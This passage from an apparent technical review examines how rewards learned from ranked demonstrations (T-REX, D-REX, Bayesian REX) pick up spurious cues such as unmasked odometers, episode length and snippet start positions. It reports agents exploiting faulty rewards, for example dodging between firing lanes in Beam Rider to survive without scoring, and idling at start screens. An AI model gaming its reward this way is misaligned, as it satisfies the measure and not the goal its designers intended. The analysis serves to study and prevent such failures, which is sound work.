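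Michaud and colleagues give a simple example of a learned reward that depends on a record of success. In a small grid world, an agent earned 1 for moving onto a goal block, which it then covered. The regression network seemed to have learned to output 1 whenever the image contained no goal block. When the researchers deleted the block from the image, the output was close to 1 even though the agent had not reached the goal. Agents trained on this reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a version with two goals, because the only way to make a goal disappear was to reach it. The researchers point out that the same reward would have failed completely if the grid world had contained an object that deleted the goals. By this standard the bricks are a fairly safe cue, since the player cannot remove one without hitting it.

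**Block colours in Q\*bert.** The player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. Within a level, the changed blocks are progress in the same sense as missing bricks. But the colours also differ between levels. The observation with the highest predicted reward came from the second level, where the blocks turn from yellow to blue, so a network could use the colour scheme as a level number. The colour scheme would then be a training-stage cue, because a player has to finish the first level to see the new colours but gets no points just for being on the second. The map showed weight on various blocks, but Brown and colleagues say it is difficult to attach any meaning to it, so it doesn't show whether the network used the colours as progress or as a cue.

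**Barriers in Space Invaders.** The observation with the highest predicted reward had no aliens left and the protective barriers intact, a state no demonstration had reached. The map's weight was on the barriers, with none on the player's ship. The observation with the lowest predicted reward was the very start of a game, where the weight was on both aliens and barriers.

Destroyed aliens are a sign of progress, as missing bricks are. The barriers are a less convincing sign, because the player scores by shooting aliens and the barriers only provide shelter. Their condition can still depend on how long the game has lasted and how the player has used them. The maps show the size of a change in reward but not its direction, so it is unclear whether the network favoured intact or worn barriers. The agent trained on this reward scored 1,032.5, against 600 for the best demonstration, so any weight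 on the barriers did not prevent it from learning to shoot.

**The odometer in Enduro.** The odometer is the clearest case in these maps of a status display that the mask left visible. The T-REX mask covered the bottom half of the dashboard, but the maps for both observations showed some weight on the odometer, so it must have remained visible. An odometer shows the distance driven since the start, which is speed added up over time. If points accrue in proportion to speed, as Ibarz and colleagues describe, the odometer is nearly a second score counter.

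The weight the network gave to the odometer may not have done any harm. The agent scored 586.8 in Enduro, against 84 for the best demonstration, and an agent can only raise the odometer by driving. The network also gave weight to the player's car, the sides of the road and the other cars. But the result is weaker evidence than it first appears that T-REX can infer the aim of a game from the play alone.

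An Enduro task used by Christiano and colleagues shows how a status display could mislead. Labellers had to prefer clips in which the car stayed level with the other cars. Speed and distance are poor guides to what the person wants in this task, and a reward that relied on them could encourage the agent to drive away from the other cars.

In other games, the features highlighted by the maps seem more relevant to play. In Beam Rider, the maps highlighted approaching enemies and the shot that destroyed one of them. In Seaquest, they highlighted the submarine and nearby enemies, and in Pong mainly the ball. Brown and colleagues conclude that the networks seem to be learning relevant features. This conclusion is fair for these three games, but less so for Space Invaders and Enduro. Two extreme observations per game are also a small sample, and a map of what the network responds to does not show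 how an agent trained on the reward will behave.

### What a mask can hide from the task

Some displays that track training progress also matter for playing well. A Seaquest submarine has to surface for air, and the oxygen meter shows when. Christiano and colleagues told their labellers that running out of air was "very bad". The T-REX mask hides the meter, so the reward network can receive identical images of a submarine with a full tank and one about to run out. It must then give both the same reward, although a person would judge them very differently.

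The effect of hiding the oxygen meter depends on whether it is hidden only from the reward model or from the agent too. Brown and colleagues describe applying masks when learning and predicting rewards. If the agent can still see the meter, it may learn to surface, because running out of air cuts off its future reward. If the meter were also hidden from the agent, it would have to guess when to surface.

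The Atari results do not show whether hiding the oxygen meter in Seaquest hurt the agent. The T-REX agent only slightly beat the best demonstration, which is weak evidence either way. Ibarz and colleagues, who describe no mask on the meter, found that their agents never learned to resurface. They attribute this to removing the boundaries between episodes. With only a small penalty for the end of a game, an agent gained more by staying down and shooting than it lost by running out of air. They add that preferences did not capture how much more bringing all the divers to the surface was worth than shooting enemies. In Hero, masking the power level and inventory may have contributed to the T-REX agent's failure to score, but no experiment separates the mask's effect from that of poor extrapolation or the game's complexity.

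Tien and colleagues directly measured the harm from hiding relevant information, though they used lists of numerical features rather than screen images. In Feeding, their spoon-feeding task, the true reward depends partly on where the food ends up. They trained one reward network on all the relevant features and another without any information about the food.

| Reward used to train the agent | Average true return | Success |
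|---|---:|---:|
| Learned, all relevant features visible | 126.1 | 97.3% |
| Learned, food hidden | −120.8 | 4.0% |
| True reward, agent cannot observe the food | 128.9 | 99.0% |

The last row shows that an agent can do this task without observing the food, as long as the reward takes the food into account. So the collapse in the second row came from the learned reward, not from the agent's limited view. The robot trained on that reward moved the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

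(The 97.3% is much higher than the 60% that the same paper reports for Feeding in its main experiment. The set-ups evidently differ, so the comparison within this table is safer than any comparison between the two experiments.)

Hiding the food also changed how the network weighted the remaining features. It gave more weight to one joint angle and two components of the robot's action, none of which had any bearing on the true reward, and to one component of the distance between spoon and mouth. The labels still reflected what had happened to the food, and the network could fit them only through the features it still had. Masking one cue on a screen could likewise strengthen another. If the outcome of a Seaquest game depends on air and the meter is masked, training may put more weight on something else that varies with the air supply.

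In this case, the problem was partly detectable from the recordings used to learn the reward. Tien and colleagues computed EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions that is zero when they are equivalent. On those recordings, the network without the food features was 0.684 from the true reward, compared with 0.165 for the network with all of them. But this check requires the true reward, which a user of T-REX does not have.

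A mask can also introduce a difference between sources. Ibarz and colleagues discovered by accident that they had blanked the score slightly differently in the expert demonstrations and in the agent's own frames. This misalignment reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. Adding noise and further regularisation to make the agent more robust only hurt performance. They report this as a weakness of the agent, which learned partly by imitating the demonstrations, and not of the reward model. But a reward model could be vulnerable too. In some of their experiments, the program automatically labelled clips from the demonstrations as better than clips from the agent's first attempts. If the edge of the black rectangle differs between the two sources, that difference predicts every one of those labels.

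### Training with the masks off

The natural way to measure the effect of masking is to train the same reward network twice on the same ranked trajectories, once with the displays visible and once with them hidden. Christiano and colleagues, Ibarz and colleagues, and Brown and colleagues all introduced their masks as a precaution, and none of them reports a run without masks. There is a strong argument that an unmasked score would dominate a T-REX reward, but these papers don't measure how large the effect is in practice. They don't measure the effect of the game-specific masks either. Hiding the sector number in Beam Rider could make a large difference, or the network might have ignored the number anyway.

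Comparing results between the papers does not isolate the effect of masking. In Enduro, without demonstrations, Ibarz and colleagues reached a score of about 1,600 with 6,800 labels, while Christiano and colleagues scored 0 with 5,500. Christiano and colleagues blanked the speedometer, and Ibarz and colleagues describe no such mask. However, the two studies also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and Ibarz and colleagues attribute the differences in results to the algorithms.

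The closest evidence comes from the feature-removal experiments of Tien and colleagues, in which hiding irrelevant inputs sometimes helped and hiding relevant ones did great damage. Some Atari displays, such as the oxygen meter, are partly a cue and partly something the player needs, and these results do not show whether masking them would do more good or harm.

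## Episode length and timers: when the learned reward favours staying alive

Masking the screen does not hide how long a trajectory lasted. Suppose a reward network has learned nothing about the game and outputs the same small positive number $c$ for every observation. Its total reward over a trajectory of $T$ steps is $cT$. When the ranking loss compares trajectories $i$ and $j$, the difference is $c(T_j - T_i)$, which has the right sign whenever the better trajectory lasted longer. The four Breakout checkpoints that Brown and colleagues measured had average episodes of 203, 608, 849 and 1,021 steps. With $c = 0.01$, the predicted probability that the last checkpoint beats the first is 0.9997, and for the pair closest in length it is still 0.85.

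T-REX mostly avoids this by comparing snippets of equal length $L$, so that $cL$ appears on both sides and cancels. Adding any constant, positive or negative, to every prediction shifts both sums equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so training on these comparisons pushes $c$ neither up nor down. The overall level of the reward therefore depends on accidents such as the network's starting weights. This level matters when a new agent trains on the reward in episodes whose length depends on the agent's behaviour.

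Enduro was the exception. Brown and colleagues compared whole trajectories for that game, so episode length could have influenced the learned reward directly. It probably had little effect, because average episode length ranged only from 3,322 to 3,389 steps in later measurements on checkpoints from about the same stretch of Enduro training.

### A reward that depends only on the clock

Let the reward at step $t$ be $c_t$, whatever the agent does, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, the number by which the learning algorithm multiplies a reward for each step of delay. An episode of $T$ steps is worth

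$$C(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t c_t$$

If every episode lasts exactly $H$ steps, $C(H)$ is the same for every policy, so it cannot change which policy is best. This holds whether $c_t$ is constant, rises steadily or varies irregularly.

If the agent can affect $T$, one more step changes the total by $\gamma^T c_T$. A positive $c_T$ therefore favours prolonging the episode, and a negative one favours ending it. If the reward is negative early and positive late, the best choice can be either to end the episode immediately or to prolong it as long as possible. The learning algorithm counts all reward after the episode ends as zero, which is worse than continuing if every reward is positive and better if every reward is negative.

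The bonus also determines how many extra steps are worth losing a point for. If the learned reward is 1 for each point scored and 0.01 for each step, then without discounting the agent should give up a point whenever doing so extends the episode by more than 100 steps.

### What the sigmoid does to the total

In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues reduced problems with the scale of the reward by passing the network's output $r$ through a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-r})$, before giving it to PPO. The result is always between 0 and 1, so every step receives a positive reward, even when $r$ is very negative. The sigmoid preserves the order of the rewards for any two observations, but it can reverse the order of two trajectories' total rewards.

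The following example is our own arithmetic, not an experimental result. It compares a short game that the network rates highly with a long game that it rates poorly.

| | Short game | Long game |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steps | 200 | 1,000 |
| Network output per step | 2.197 | −0.405 |
| Sum of outputs | 439 | −405 |
| Reward per step after the sigmoid | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Total reward, no discount | 180 | 400 |
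| Total reward, discount of 0.99 | 78 | 40 |

The short game has a much higher total reward under the raw outputs, but after the sigmoid the long game's total is more than twice the short game's. Discounting at 0.99, a common choice for Atari, puts the short game ahead again because rewards hundreds of steps away count for very little. At that discount, even an endless stream of 0.4 per step adds up to only 40.

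Discounting limits the survival bonus but doesn't remove it. If both games gave a reward of 0.9 per step, the long one would still have the higher discounted return, 90 to 78. If the short game ended before step 59, its return would be lower than that of the long, low-reward game.

### Longer games of Pong

Brown and colleagues found that the reward T-REX learned for Pong overfitted to the demonstrations and favoured longer games without a significant win or loss. This is the clearest report of a survival preference in T-REX itself.

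A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. The best of the 12 demonstrations lost by 6 points and the average one by 15.6. Among losing players, a better player wins more points before the game ends, so better games tend to be longer. The relation reverses among winning players, because a 21–0 victory can be as quick as a 21–0 defeat. The demonstrations included no wins, so nothing in them contradicted the rule that longer games are better.

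The T-REX agent's average score of −2.0 beat the best demonstration, making this one of seven games in which T-REX did so, but it is also roughly the score we would expect from an agent that aims for long, even games. The sigmoid and the rule for choosing where snippets start may both have contributed, but no experiment separates their effects.

### A policy that does nothing

Bayesian REX (Brown et al., 2020) provides the most direct test of a survival bonus. It averages the predictions of many sampled reward functions. Unlike T-REX, it sums rewards over whole trajectories, so their length can directly affect the comparison. It also rejects any reward function that gives the worst demonstration a negative total, which favours a positive reward per step. It omits the sigmoid because performance was better without it.

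The researchers noticed that trajectory length was highly correlated with the true score and suspected that the learned reward might add a small amount at every step. To check, they evaluated a policy that never acts, which scored no points in any of the five games. The checkpoint in the table is the last of four saved while a PPO agent trained on the true reward.

| Game | Steps, doing nothing | Steps, checkpoint | Predicted return, doing nothing | Predicted return, checkpoint |
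|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beam Rider | 99,994 | 2,965 | 102.5 | 57.6 |
| Breakout | 7,000 | 1,021 | 41.2 | 13.9 |
| Seaquest | 99,994 | 2,265 | 2,471.6 | 55.8 |
| Enduro | 3,322 | 3,888 | 245.9 | 526.2 |
| Space Invaders | 504 | 848 | 18.8 | 150.5 |

In three of the five games, the do-nothing policy outlasts the checkpoint and has a higher predicted return. In Breakout it never releases the ball, and in Beam Rider and Seaquest it survives until the emulator times out. In the other two games, doing nothing does not prolong play, and the predicted returns are correctly low.

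Dividing the predicted returns by the number of steps shows that the problem differs between games. In Seaquest, the reward is about 0.025 per step for both policies, so on these trajectories it is practically a step counter. In Beam Rider, the reward averages about 0.019 per step for the checkpoint and only 0.001 for the do-nothing policy. That reward does distinguish playing from doing nothing, but the do-nothing policy still gets a higher predicted return because its episode lasts nearly 100,000 steps.

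With a discount factor of 0.99, and assuming these averages hold throughout, doing nothing in Beam Rider has a return of about 0.1, compared with about 1.9 for playing. An agent would therefore have good reason to play, despite the undiscounted totals. Agents trained on Bayesian REX rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games, though the margin was smallest in Seaquest. A high predicted return for a do-nothing policy is a sign of a faulty reward, but it only weakly predicts how an agent trained on that reward will behave.

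There is some evidence that agents exploit the fault. An agent trained with an earlier version of Bayesian REX learned to press left and right repeatedly in Beam Rider, which kept its ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes. It survived for a very long time but averaged 2.2 points in its first 2,000 steps, compared with 2,135 for an agent trained on the true reward. In Seaquest, a variant that estimates uncertainty by switching off random weights predicted a return of 16,211 for doing nothing and 280 for the latest checkpoint. An agent trained on that variant's reward scored zero in every test game. An idle agent would also score zero, but Brown and colleagues do not describe what this one did.

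The reward functions sampled by Bayesian REX can disagree, which offers a possible warning sign. For each policy, the researchers computed the 5th percentile of the return across the samples. In Beam Rider, this was −1,557 for doing nothing, far below the weakest checkpoint's 7.9. In Breakout, doing nothing got 1.0, slightly better than the weakest checkpoint's 0.5, while an agent with a true game score of 401 got −370. The researchers suggest that this good agent looked risky because no demonstration had reached the upper rows of bricks. In Seaquest, doing nothing got 842.5, far above any checkpoint. The check therefore gave a clear warning in only one of the three games where doing nothing prolongs play.

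A more effective remedy was to record the do-nothing policy, rank the recording below all the demonstrations and sample the reward functions again. In Seaquest, adding one 3,000-step recording lowered the predicted return for doing nothing from 2,471.6 to −321.7. In Breakout, the researchers added a recording of the do-nothing policy at the bottom of the ranking and one of the agent that scored 401 at the top. The predicted return for doing nothing fell from 41.2 to −5.0, and the good agent's rose from 98.2 to 606.8. The remedy only works for loopholes that someone has already thought of, and probably nobody would have thought to record the left-right manoeuvre in Beam Rider before an agent found it.

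Length also affected the ratings of human play. One of the researchers played Space Invaders in eight different ways, with one recording of each. Hiding behind a barrier and never shooting lasted 938 steps and got a predicted return of 83.0. Shooting only the aliens in two columns scored 315 points in 728 steps but got a predicted return of 56.2. When the researchers compared only the first 600 steps of each recording, shooting ranked slightly higher, at 34.6 to 32.4. The best recording got 47.8 over the same 600 steps, so hiding still got about two thirds as much as playing well.

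Brown and colleagues also evaluated the do-nothing policy with an ensemble of five ordinary T-REX networks trained on snippets. The ensemble rated it below the weakest checkpoint in all five games. The Breakout figures suggest that this was because the ensemble penalised length itself, not because equal-length snippets had worked. The do-nothing policy ran about 99,800 steps longer than the weakest checkpoint and was rated 39,338 lower. An agent that scored 389 points ran about 13,600 steps longer than that checkpoint and was rated 5,390 lower. Both lost about 0.4 per extra step, which seems to be why the ensemble placed the second agent, one of the best players, below a checkpoint that scored 1.8.

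We would expect this if training on snippets does not determine the level of the reward, and the level happens to be negative. These outputs would favour ending the game quickly if the agent received them directly, but a sigmoid would make the reward positive at each of these steps. In Beam Rider, Enduro and Space Invaders, the ensemble correctly rated the good agents above the weakest checkpoint, so the level is not always badly placed.

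### An agent paid only to survive

If the sigmoid makes the reward positive at every step, a learned reward might produce good Atari scores even if it contains no information about the game. Brown and colleagues tested this in their paper on D-REX, a relative of T-REX that creates its own ranked trajectories by adding noise to an imitated policy. They trained a PPO agent in the same way as the D-REX agent but gave it a reward of 1 for every step.

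| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX agent | Survival-only agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

The D-REX agent scored higher in every game except Pong, and the researchers conclude that the method learns more than a bonus for long episodes. The evidence is strongest in Enduro and Seaquest. It is weaker in Beam Rider and Q*bert because the gap between the two agents is smaller than the standard deviation of the D-REX agent's scores.

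The survival-only agent also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, without using any demonstrations. Outscoring the demonstrations in those games is therefore not good evidence that a method has learned what the game rewards. T-REX scored 3,335.7 in Beam Rider, well below the survival-only agent, although the two figures come from separate papers. In the other six games, T-REX scored higher than the survival-only agent.

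Brown and colleagues attribute the failures in Enduro and Seaquest to the agent's ability to make an episode arbitrarily long by doing nothing. This explanation fits Seaquest but fits Enduro less well, because in the later Bayesian REX measurements an idle Enduro episode lasted 3,322 steps, about as long as episodes from the two weakest checkpoints. The better agents lasted longer, up to 7,249 steps. We think it more likely that the agent fails in Enduro because the first improvements in driving do not lengthen the game, so a beginner cannot learn from a reward for survival.

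The comparison with D-REX is also slightly uneven. For each game, the D-REX ranking had four 500-step recordings of doing nothing at the bottom. Without them, the learned reward was often slightly positive for staying alive, and some agents stayed at the start screen to accumulate it. Part of D-REX's lead in Seaquest may therefore come from these recordings rather than the rest of the ranking. The researchers acknowledge that adding them builds in some knowledge of the task, and that doing nothing may be the best policy in extremely risky situations.

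### Making every episode the same length

The derivation above suggests preventing the agent from changing the length of its episodes. In their robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced early endings, such as those after a fall, with a penalty that the reward model had to learn. On Atari, they still restarted the game when it ended but did not tell the agent, so play looked like one continuous episode.

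The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning and imitation algorithms, now has a warning headed "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful". It notes that episodes usually end in success, such as reaching the top of the hill in MountainCar, or failure, such as dropping the pole in CartPole. An answer to a forum question about the warning, *why could there be information leak*, uses CartPole as an example. A CartPole episode ends when the pole falls or after 500 steps, so any constant positive reward teaches an agent to balance the pole, and a method that had learned only such a constant could appear to have learned the task.

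The imitation library's tutorial *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons on Atari* shows how to fix episode length in code. It wraps the game Asteroids in an automatic reset from seals, a companion library of test environments. The wrapper starts a new game whenever one ends, and a time limit stops the episode after 100 steps. The tutorial uses this limit to save time and recommends a much longer one for real training. It also turns off the option that allows episodes of varying length.

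With automatic resets, a constant reward per step adds the same total for every policy, but a reward that rises with time since the current game began still favours survival. For example, if the reward rises by 0.001 per step and returns to zero at each reset, one game of 1,000 steps earns about 500, while ten games of 100 steps earn about 50 in total. A network that gives higher rewards to late-game screens could have this effect even if the screen shows no timer.

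Fixing the episode length slows training because, according to the imitation library's documentation, episodes keep running after the outcome is settled. It also means that the agent no longer loses future rewards by dying, so the learned reward has to discourage dying. If it doesn't, agents may not learn to stay alive. The Seaquest agents of Ibarz and colleagues, for example, never learned to surface for air.

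Tasks that end when the agent succeeds need more care. Suppose a goal is 100 steps away and the learned reward rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal. If reaching the goal sends the agent back to the start, an agent that keeps reaching it earns about 500 in a 1,000-step episode, while one that stops just short and waits earns about 950, because each reset returns the agent to states with low reward. An experimenter can instead leave the agent at the goal until the episode ends, which makes finishing worth at least as much as waiting. But the reward network then has to rate the finished state correctly, and recordings that stop at the moment of success contain almost no examples of it.

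Removing visible timers is a narrower precaution, because it keeps the network from getting the time directly from the screen, but other features can still reveal it. In Bayesian REX, the network's pretraining includes predicting how many steps separate two frames. Brown and colleagues observed that in Breakout many of the resulting features changed steadily during play and so tracked elapsed time. If the task has a deadline, hiding the timer also removes relevant information, as masking the oxygen meter does in Seaquest.

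## Position within the episode: what time-aligned snippet sampling does

Whether a snippet's position in the episode can leak into the learned reward depends largely on how the experimenter chooses where the two snippets start. For most of their Atari games, Brown and colleagues followed a fixed rule:

1. Cut a snippet at random from the worse trajectory, and note its starting timestep, $t_i$.
2. Cut a snippet of the same length from the better trajectory, at random among those whose starting timestep $t_j$ satisfies $t_j \ge t_i$.

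They found that this worked better than choosing both snippets at random. They suggest this is likely because the rule eliminates pairs that compare a late part of a worse trajectory with an early part of a better one, and because it encourages reward functions that rise as the player advances through the game.

A simple example shows why the eliminated pairs could do harm. Suppose two games of Breakout both last 1,000 steps, and the weaker player removes a brick every 100 steps and the stronger player every 50. If the weaker player's snippet starts at step 800 and the stronger player's at step 200, the weaker player has already removed 8 bricks and the stronger player only 4. A network that rewards missing bricks would rank this pair wrongly, even though missing bricks are a sensible measure of progress. If both starting points are random, it ranks a quarter of all pairs wrongly. A network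 that counts only the bricks broken during the snippet would not make this mistake, because the stronger player breaks them twice as fast throughout. The rule therefore helps mainly when the reward depends on accumulated progress, or when a game gives more points later on.

### Three samplers compared

A stricter rule, same-start sampling, would also remove the misleading pairs. Both snippets start at the same timestep, so the stronger Breakout player is always ahead. The table compares the two rules against independent random starts, for episodes of equal length with $N$ possible starting points. The percentages are for large $N$, and the last row uses the two Breakout players.

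| | Independent starts | Same start | T-REX rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average lead of the better snippet, in steps | 0 | 0 | N/4 |
| Better snippet starts later | 50% | never | nearly always |
| Worse snippet starts later | 50% | never | never |
| Missing bricks order the pair correctly | 75% | 100% | 100% |

If the two snippets' start times are sampled independently, the clock predicts the label no better than chance, and the pairs that push the clock's weight up balance those that push it down. But if points come faster late in the game, the best weight on the clock is negative, because the network has to discount the points that are due to a snippet's position. If both snippets start at the same time, the clock adds the same amount to each snippet's summed reward and cancels.

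Under the T-REX rule, the better start is equally likely to be any timestep from $t_i$ to $N-1$, so its average lead is $(N-1-t_i)/2$. Averaging over all values of $t_i$ gives

$$E[t_j - t_i] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\frac{N-1-t}{2} = \frac{N-1}{4}$$

With 1,000 possible starts, the better snippet starts about 250 steps later on average. The two snippets start at the same step in fewer than 1% of pairs, and the better one starts later in all the others. A reward that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the episode therefore ranks nearly every pair correctly, regardless of what happens in the game. For two 50-step snippets that start 250 steps apart, the summed rewards differ by 12.5, and the loss is below 0.00001.

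The T-REX rule thus removes one error but adds a positional cue, because it discards the pairs that would have lowered the learned reward's weight on elapsed time.

This puts opening frames at the greatest disadvantage. The first tenth of the episode contains 10% of the worse snippets' starts but only about 0.5% of the better snippets', so a snippet that starts there is on the losing side about 95% of the time. The last tenth contains 10% of the worse starts and 33% of the better ones, so a snippet that starts there is on the winning side about 77% of the time.

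The cue would exist even if the ranking were meaningless. Suppose an experimenter records 12 games of equal length from a single checkpoint and ranks them by drawing lots. With independent or same-start sampling, no network could predict the labels of new games better than chance. With the T-REX rule, a network that can tell how far into a game each snippet occurs would get nearly all of them right, because the rule uses the ranking to determine which snippet comes later. High accuracy on pairs sampled this way is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned what makes one attempt better than another.

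Same-start sampling removes elapsed time as a cue, but it does not remove every cue that builds up over an episode. A visible score counter would still be a cue to training stage, as in the earlier example of two snippets that both start at step 300.

### When better attempts last longer

If better attempts last longer, choosing the two start times independently tends to make the better snippet start later. Suppose a snippet can start anywhere in the first 500 steps of the worse trajectory and the first 1,500 of the better one. The worse snippet can start later only if the better one starts in its first 500 steps, which happens a third of the time, and it does so in half of those cases. The better snippet therefore starts later with probability $1 - 500/3000$, or about 83%, and on average it starts 500 steps later.

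In general, the better trajectory's snippet starts later with probability $1 - m/2M$, where $m$ is the range of possible start positions in the worse trajectory and $M$ is the longer range in the better one. With 50-step snippets and the average episode lengths of the four Breakout checkpoints described earlier, the strongest checkpoint's snippet would start later than the weakest's in about 92% of pairs, and the better of the two middle checkpoints would have the later snippet in 65%.

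Applying the T-REX rule to the ranges of 500 and 1,500 steps increases the average lead only from 500 to 625 steps. More importantly, it removes the 17% of pairs in which the snippet from the higher-ranked trajectory starts earlier. In games where better players survive longer, random pairing would therefore also have produced a positional cue, though a less consistent one.

Same-start sampling avoids the cue but discards data. Both snippets must start within the first 500 steps, so this pair of trajectories contributes almost nothing from the last two thirds of the better game. Across a set of recordings, the sampling would never include the part of the longest game that comes after all the others have ended. An agent that plays better than the demonstrations may spend much of its time on such late-game screens, and the network would have to rate them without having been trained on similar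 ones.

The T-REX rule needs an extra convention when the worse trajectory is longer, because a snippet starting near its end would leave no room for a later start in the better one. The code in *ding.reward_model.trex_reward_model* draws the worse snippet's start from the range that the shorter trajectory allows, and the better snippet's start from between that point and the end of the better trajectory. The final stretch of a long, bad game is therefore never compared with a shorter, better one. This is unfortunate, because snippets of a player stalling for thousands of steps would teach the network not to reward survival.

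A comment in the same code calls the sampler a "progress prior". The module applies the sampler to every snippet pair in every task and has no option to turn it off, so DI-engine's LunarLander run used it too. In that task the craft starts high and comes down, so its height roughly indicates how far into the episode it is.

### How a network can read the time

The reward network receives four consecutive frames. They show which way the ball is moving but are too brief to show how long the game has been running, so the network has to infer this from the scene.

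The most obvious cues to position within an episode are objects that the player uses up, such as the bricks in Breakout and the aliens in Space Invaders. A new level can also look different, as in Q*bert, and the scenery changes in Enduro. In their D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues show the Enduro frame with the highest predicted reward, in which the lighting is changing, and they interpret this as the car passing from one section of the track to another. But an idle game of Enduro lasts about as long as a weak player's game, which suggests that each day of the race runs on a timer. If the light follows that timer, it shows how much time has passed regardless of what the player does.

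Even a very coarse signal of position in the episode is enough to help a network rank snippets. Suppose the network can tell only whether a frame comes from the first or second half. Under the T-REX rule with equal lengths, this signal orders 35% of pairs correctly and ties on the other 65%. Because it never misorders a pair, no pair lowers the weight the network gives it. With independent starts, it would order 25% of pairs correctly and 25% incorrectly.

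In Pong, by contrast, almost nothing builds up on the screen except the score, which the T-REX mask hides. A frame from step 1,000 can look just like one from step 100, so the sampling rule probably doesn't explain why the learned reward favors long games of Pong.

The observations that the networks rated highest and lowest give some idea of whether the networks relied on position in the episode. If position dominated, the opening frames should get the lowest ratings. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the observations that T-REX and D-REX rated lowest do look like the start of a game, but a reward for destroying aliens and bricks would also rate those observations lowest. The other games fit this pattern less well. In Beam Rider, T-REX gave its lowest rating to the moment when an enemy shot destroys the player's ship, and in Seaquest both methods gave theirs to a submarine about to be hit.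 Either can happen at any point in a game, so position does not seem to dominate the rewards in those two games.

### Why a rising reward can still help

In a game that awards no points until the player has crossed ten rooms, the true reward gives a beginner nothing to learn from. A reward that rises with each room starts to guide the agent as soon as it reaches the second. Even poor players cross the early rooms before the later ones, so the order of frames within a recording contains information about progress that the ranking of recordings does not. The T-REX sampling rule gives the network some of this information. Some methods for learning from video go further and use a frame's position in the video as the training label.

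A reward that favors later states is useful only when the agent has to do something worthwhile to reach them. In a driving task, for example, the sun sets whether or not the car overtakes anyone, so rewarding the sunset doesn't encourage overtaking. The reward can also mislead the agent when a task ends in a state similar to the one it started in, such as when a robot has to return a tool to its shelf.

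Brown and colleagues trained T-REX on ranked recordings of novice human players. In Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game where points are rare and this kind of guidance ought to help, the agent scored 0, against 2,600 for the best recording. In Ms Pacman, where the remaining dots clearly show progress, the agent scored 550.7, against 1,360 for the best recording. The researchers point out that both games require navigating a maze and balancing several objectives. These failures show that the rule doesn't reliably supply what an agent needs in such games, but they don't rule out the guidance explanation, because an agent may also explore too little to benefit from a good reward.

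### The evidence for the rule

The claim that the rule performs better than random pairing comes without a table, a list of games or a number of runs. It may well be true, but readers cannot judge how large the benefit is or which of the two suggested reasons is right. Comparing the rule with same-start sampling could help to separate the reasons, because same-start sampling also removes the misleading pairs but does not favour a reward that rises with time. Neither the T-REX paper nor the D-REX paper reports this comparison.

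For Enduro, where short snippets had failed, Brown and colleagues instead removed 0 to 5 frames from the start of each trajectory, thinned out the rest, and compared the results whole. The two sides of a pair therefore start at almost the same time, and they also end at almost the same time because weak Enduro games differ little in length. Any measure of elapsed time largely cancels between them, as in same-start sampling. The odometer reading does not, because a faster driver has covered more distance at every moment.

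Enduro was still one of T-REX's clearest successes, so the method can evidently work without the rule.

Brown and colleagues don't explain why short snippets failed, but the positional cue might. If the network learned to infer the time from the light, the agent would have received much the same reward however it drove, and would have had little to learn from. D-REX is evidence against this. It used snippets of 50 to 200 frames and applied the rule in all seven of its Atari games. It stated no exception for Enduro, and its agent there beat the best demonstration. D-REX also had 40,000 training pairs and a ranking that ran from nearly noise-free play to completely random play, which probably made good driving easier to recognise. So the failure could have come from too little data or too little contrast between the snippets.

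**Rankings by crowd workers.** Many of the crowd workers' labels were wrong. If the sampler followed these labels, it started the snippet from the trajectory labelled better no earlier than the other snippet, even when the label was wrong. Labelling errors would then weaken the link between points and rank but not the link between time and rank. The table gives label accuracy and the game scores of agents trained on each ranking. It omits Hero, where T-REX failed with either ranking.

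| Game | Correct labels | Score, true ranking | Score, crowd ranking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 221.3 | 253.2 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 586.8 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −2.0 | −13.0 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 32,345.8 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 747.3 | 655.3 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 |

In Beam Rider, more than a third of the labels were wrong, yet the agent did no worse. Performance dropped sharply in only two games: Enduro, where the time-aligned sampling rule was not used, and Pong, where almost nothing on screen shows how much time has passed. One would expect this pattern if some of T-REX's tolerance of bad labels came from the sampling rule rather than the ranking.

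This evidence is only suggestive, though. Enduro also had the least accurate labels, and Brown and colleagues attribute the failure there to those labels. Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert are the games in which an agent rewarded only for survival also beat its demonstrations, so a poor reward may be good enough there. T-REX also tolerates moderate labeling errors without the rule. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it tolerated up to about 15% wrongly ranked pairs, although the paper says only that the robot snippets were random pairs.

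The robot recordings were all the same length. If snippet start times were sampled independently, a snippet's position in the episode carried no information about the ranking, so position cannot explain what the rewards trained on these recordings learned, including the rewards fitted to training order.

**Methods without the rule.** The D-REX paper likewise states the constraint for Atari but not for its robots. Bayesian REX compares sums over whole trajectories when it samples reward functions, so there are no starting points to choose. Its pre-training still encourages the network to represent time, because it includes a time-prediction task that Brown and colleagues added to help the features encode long-term progress. They found that combining several such auxiliary tasks with the T-REX loss worked better than using either alone, but this does not isolate the effect of predicting time.

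*TROFI* drops the rule and starts each snippet at a random timestep. It ranks some of the trajectories in a fixed dataset, fits a reward to them with the T-REX loss, and uses that reward to label every recorded step. It then trains a policy on the labelled data without new interaction with the task. The training algorithm encourages the policy to stay close to the recorded actions, which limits how far it can exploit a faulty reward.

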